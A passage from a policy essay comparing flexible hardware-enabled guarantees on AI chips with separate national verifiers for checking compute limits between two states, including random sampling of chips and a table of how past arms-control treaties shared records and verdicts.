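The 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) applies the idea of joint equipment to AI chips. Each chip would have an extra processor that monitored its work and could enforce agreed rules, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. The design would be open source so that experts from any state could audit it, and software updates could change the rules.

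A and B would then have fewer verdicts to reconcile, because every device would run the same deterministic program. They would not need to find four or seven verifiers. Each device would monitor the chip's work directly instead of relying on a log that B supplied. It could also stop a forbidden run before it finished, and report that a run was within the limit without revealing the model.

Separate national verifiers need not share a flaw. If B found a secret weakness in the joint design, B could exploit it on every chip at once, and all the devices would continue to agree. A's own verifier might still detect that the cluster was drawing too much power. National verifiers can also use satellite images, whistleblowers' reports and other evidence from outside the chips. This matters because the devices cannot report on a hidden data centre whose chips lack them. National verifiers could also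 start work with existing hardware, whereas flexHEG would require new or modified chips.

An open design does not prove that the chips in B's racks match it. A could use the warhead inspectors' method and take apart a random sample. If 1% of 10,000 chips were rigged, A would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one by examining 300, provided it could recognise a rigged chip. This would destroy 300 expensive chips, and B could still tamper with the others afterwards.

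A joint device would also move some of the voting problem to its software updates. If both states had to approve each update, either could block one that closed a loophole, but if one state could approve updates alone, it could change the rules in its own favour. A and B might do best to use joint devices to produce a common record and separate verifiers to judge it alongside other evidence.

### How often states shared a record or a verdict

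The table leaves out the warhead procedure, SLAFKA and flexHEG, because none of them is an agreement between states.

| Agreement | Who produces the data | Who holds the data | Who gives the verdict | Assumed number of faulty participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early US–Soviet treaties | Each state | Each state | Each state | None stated |
| INF Treaty | Each state, partly through inspections | Each state | Each state, after talks in a commission of two | None stated |
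| Nuclear test ban | Stations owned by host states | The Data Centre, with equal access for all members | Each state; the Council may also judge compliance once the treaty takes effect | None stated |
| Chemical weapons ban | Inspectors and at least two laboratories | The secretariat; the inspected state keeps a portion of the sample | Member states, by vote | None stated |
| Iran nuclear deal | The IAEA | The IAEA | Five of eight members, on access only | None stated |

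In two of the five cases, the test ban and the chemical weapons ban, the parties agreed on a common record of the evidence. Both treaties also allow a majority to reach a common verdict on whether a state has broken the rules, but only the members of the chemical weapons ban have ever been able to use that power.
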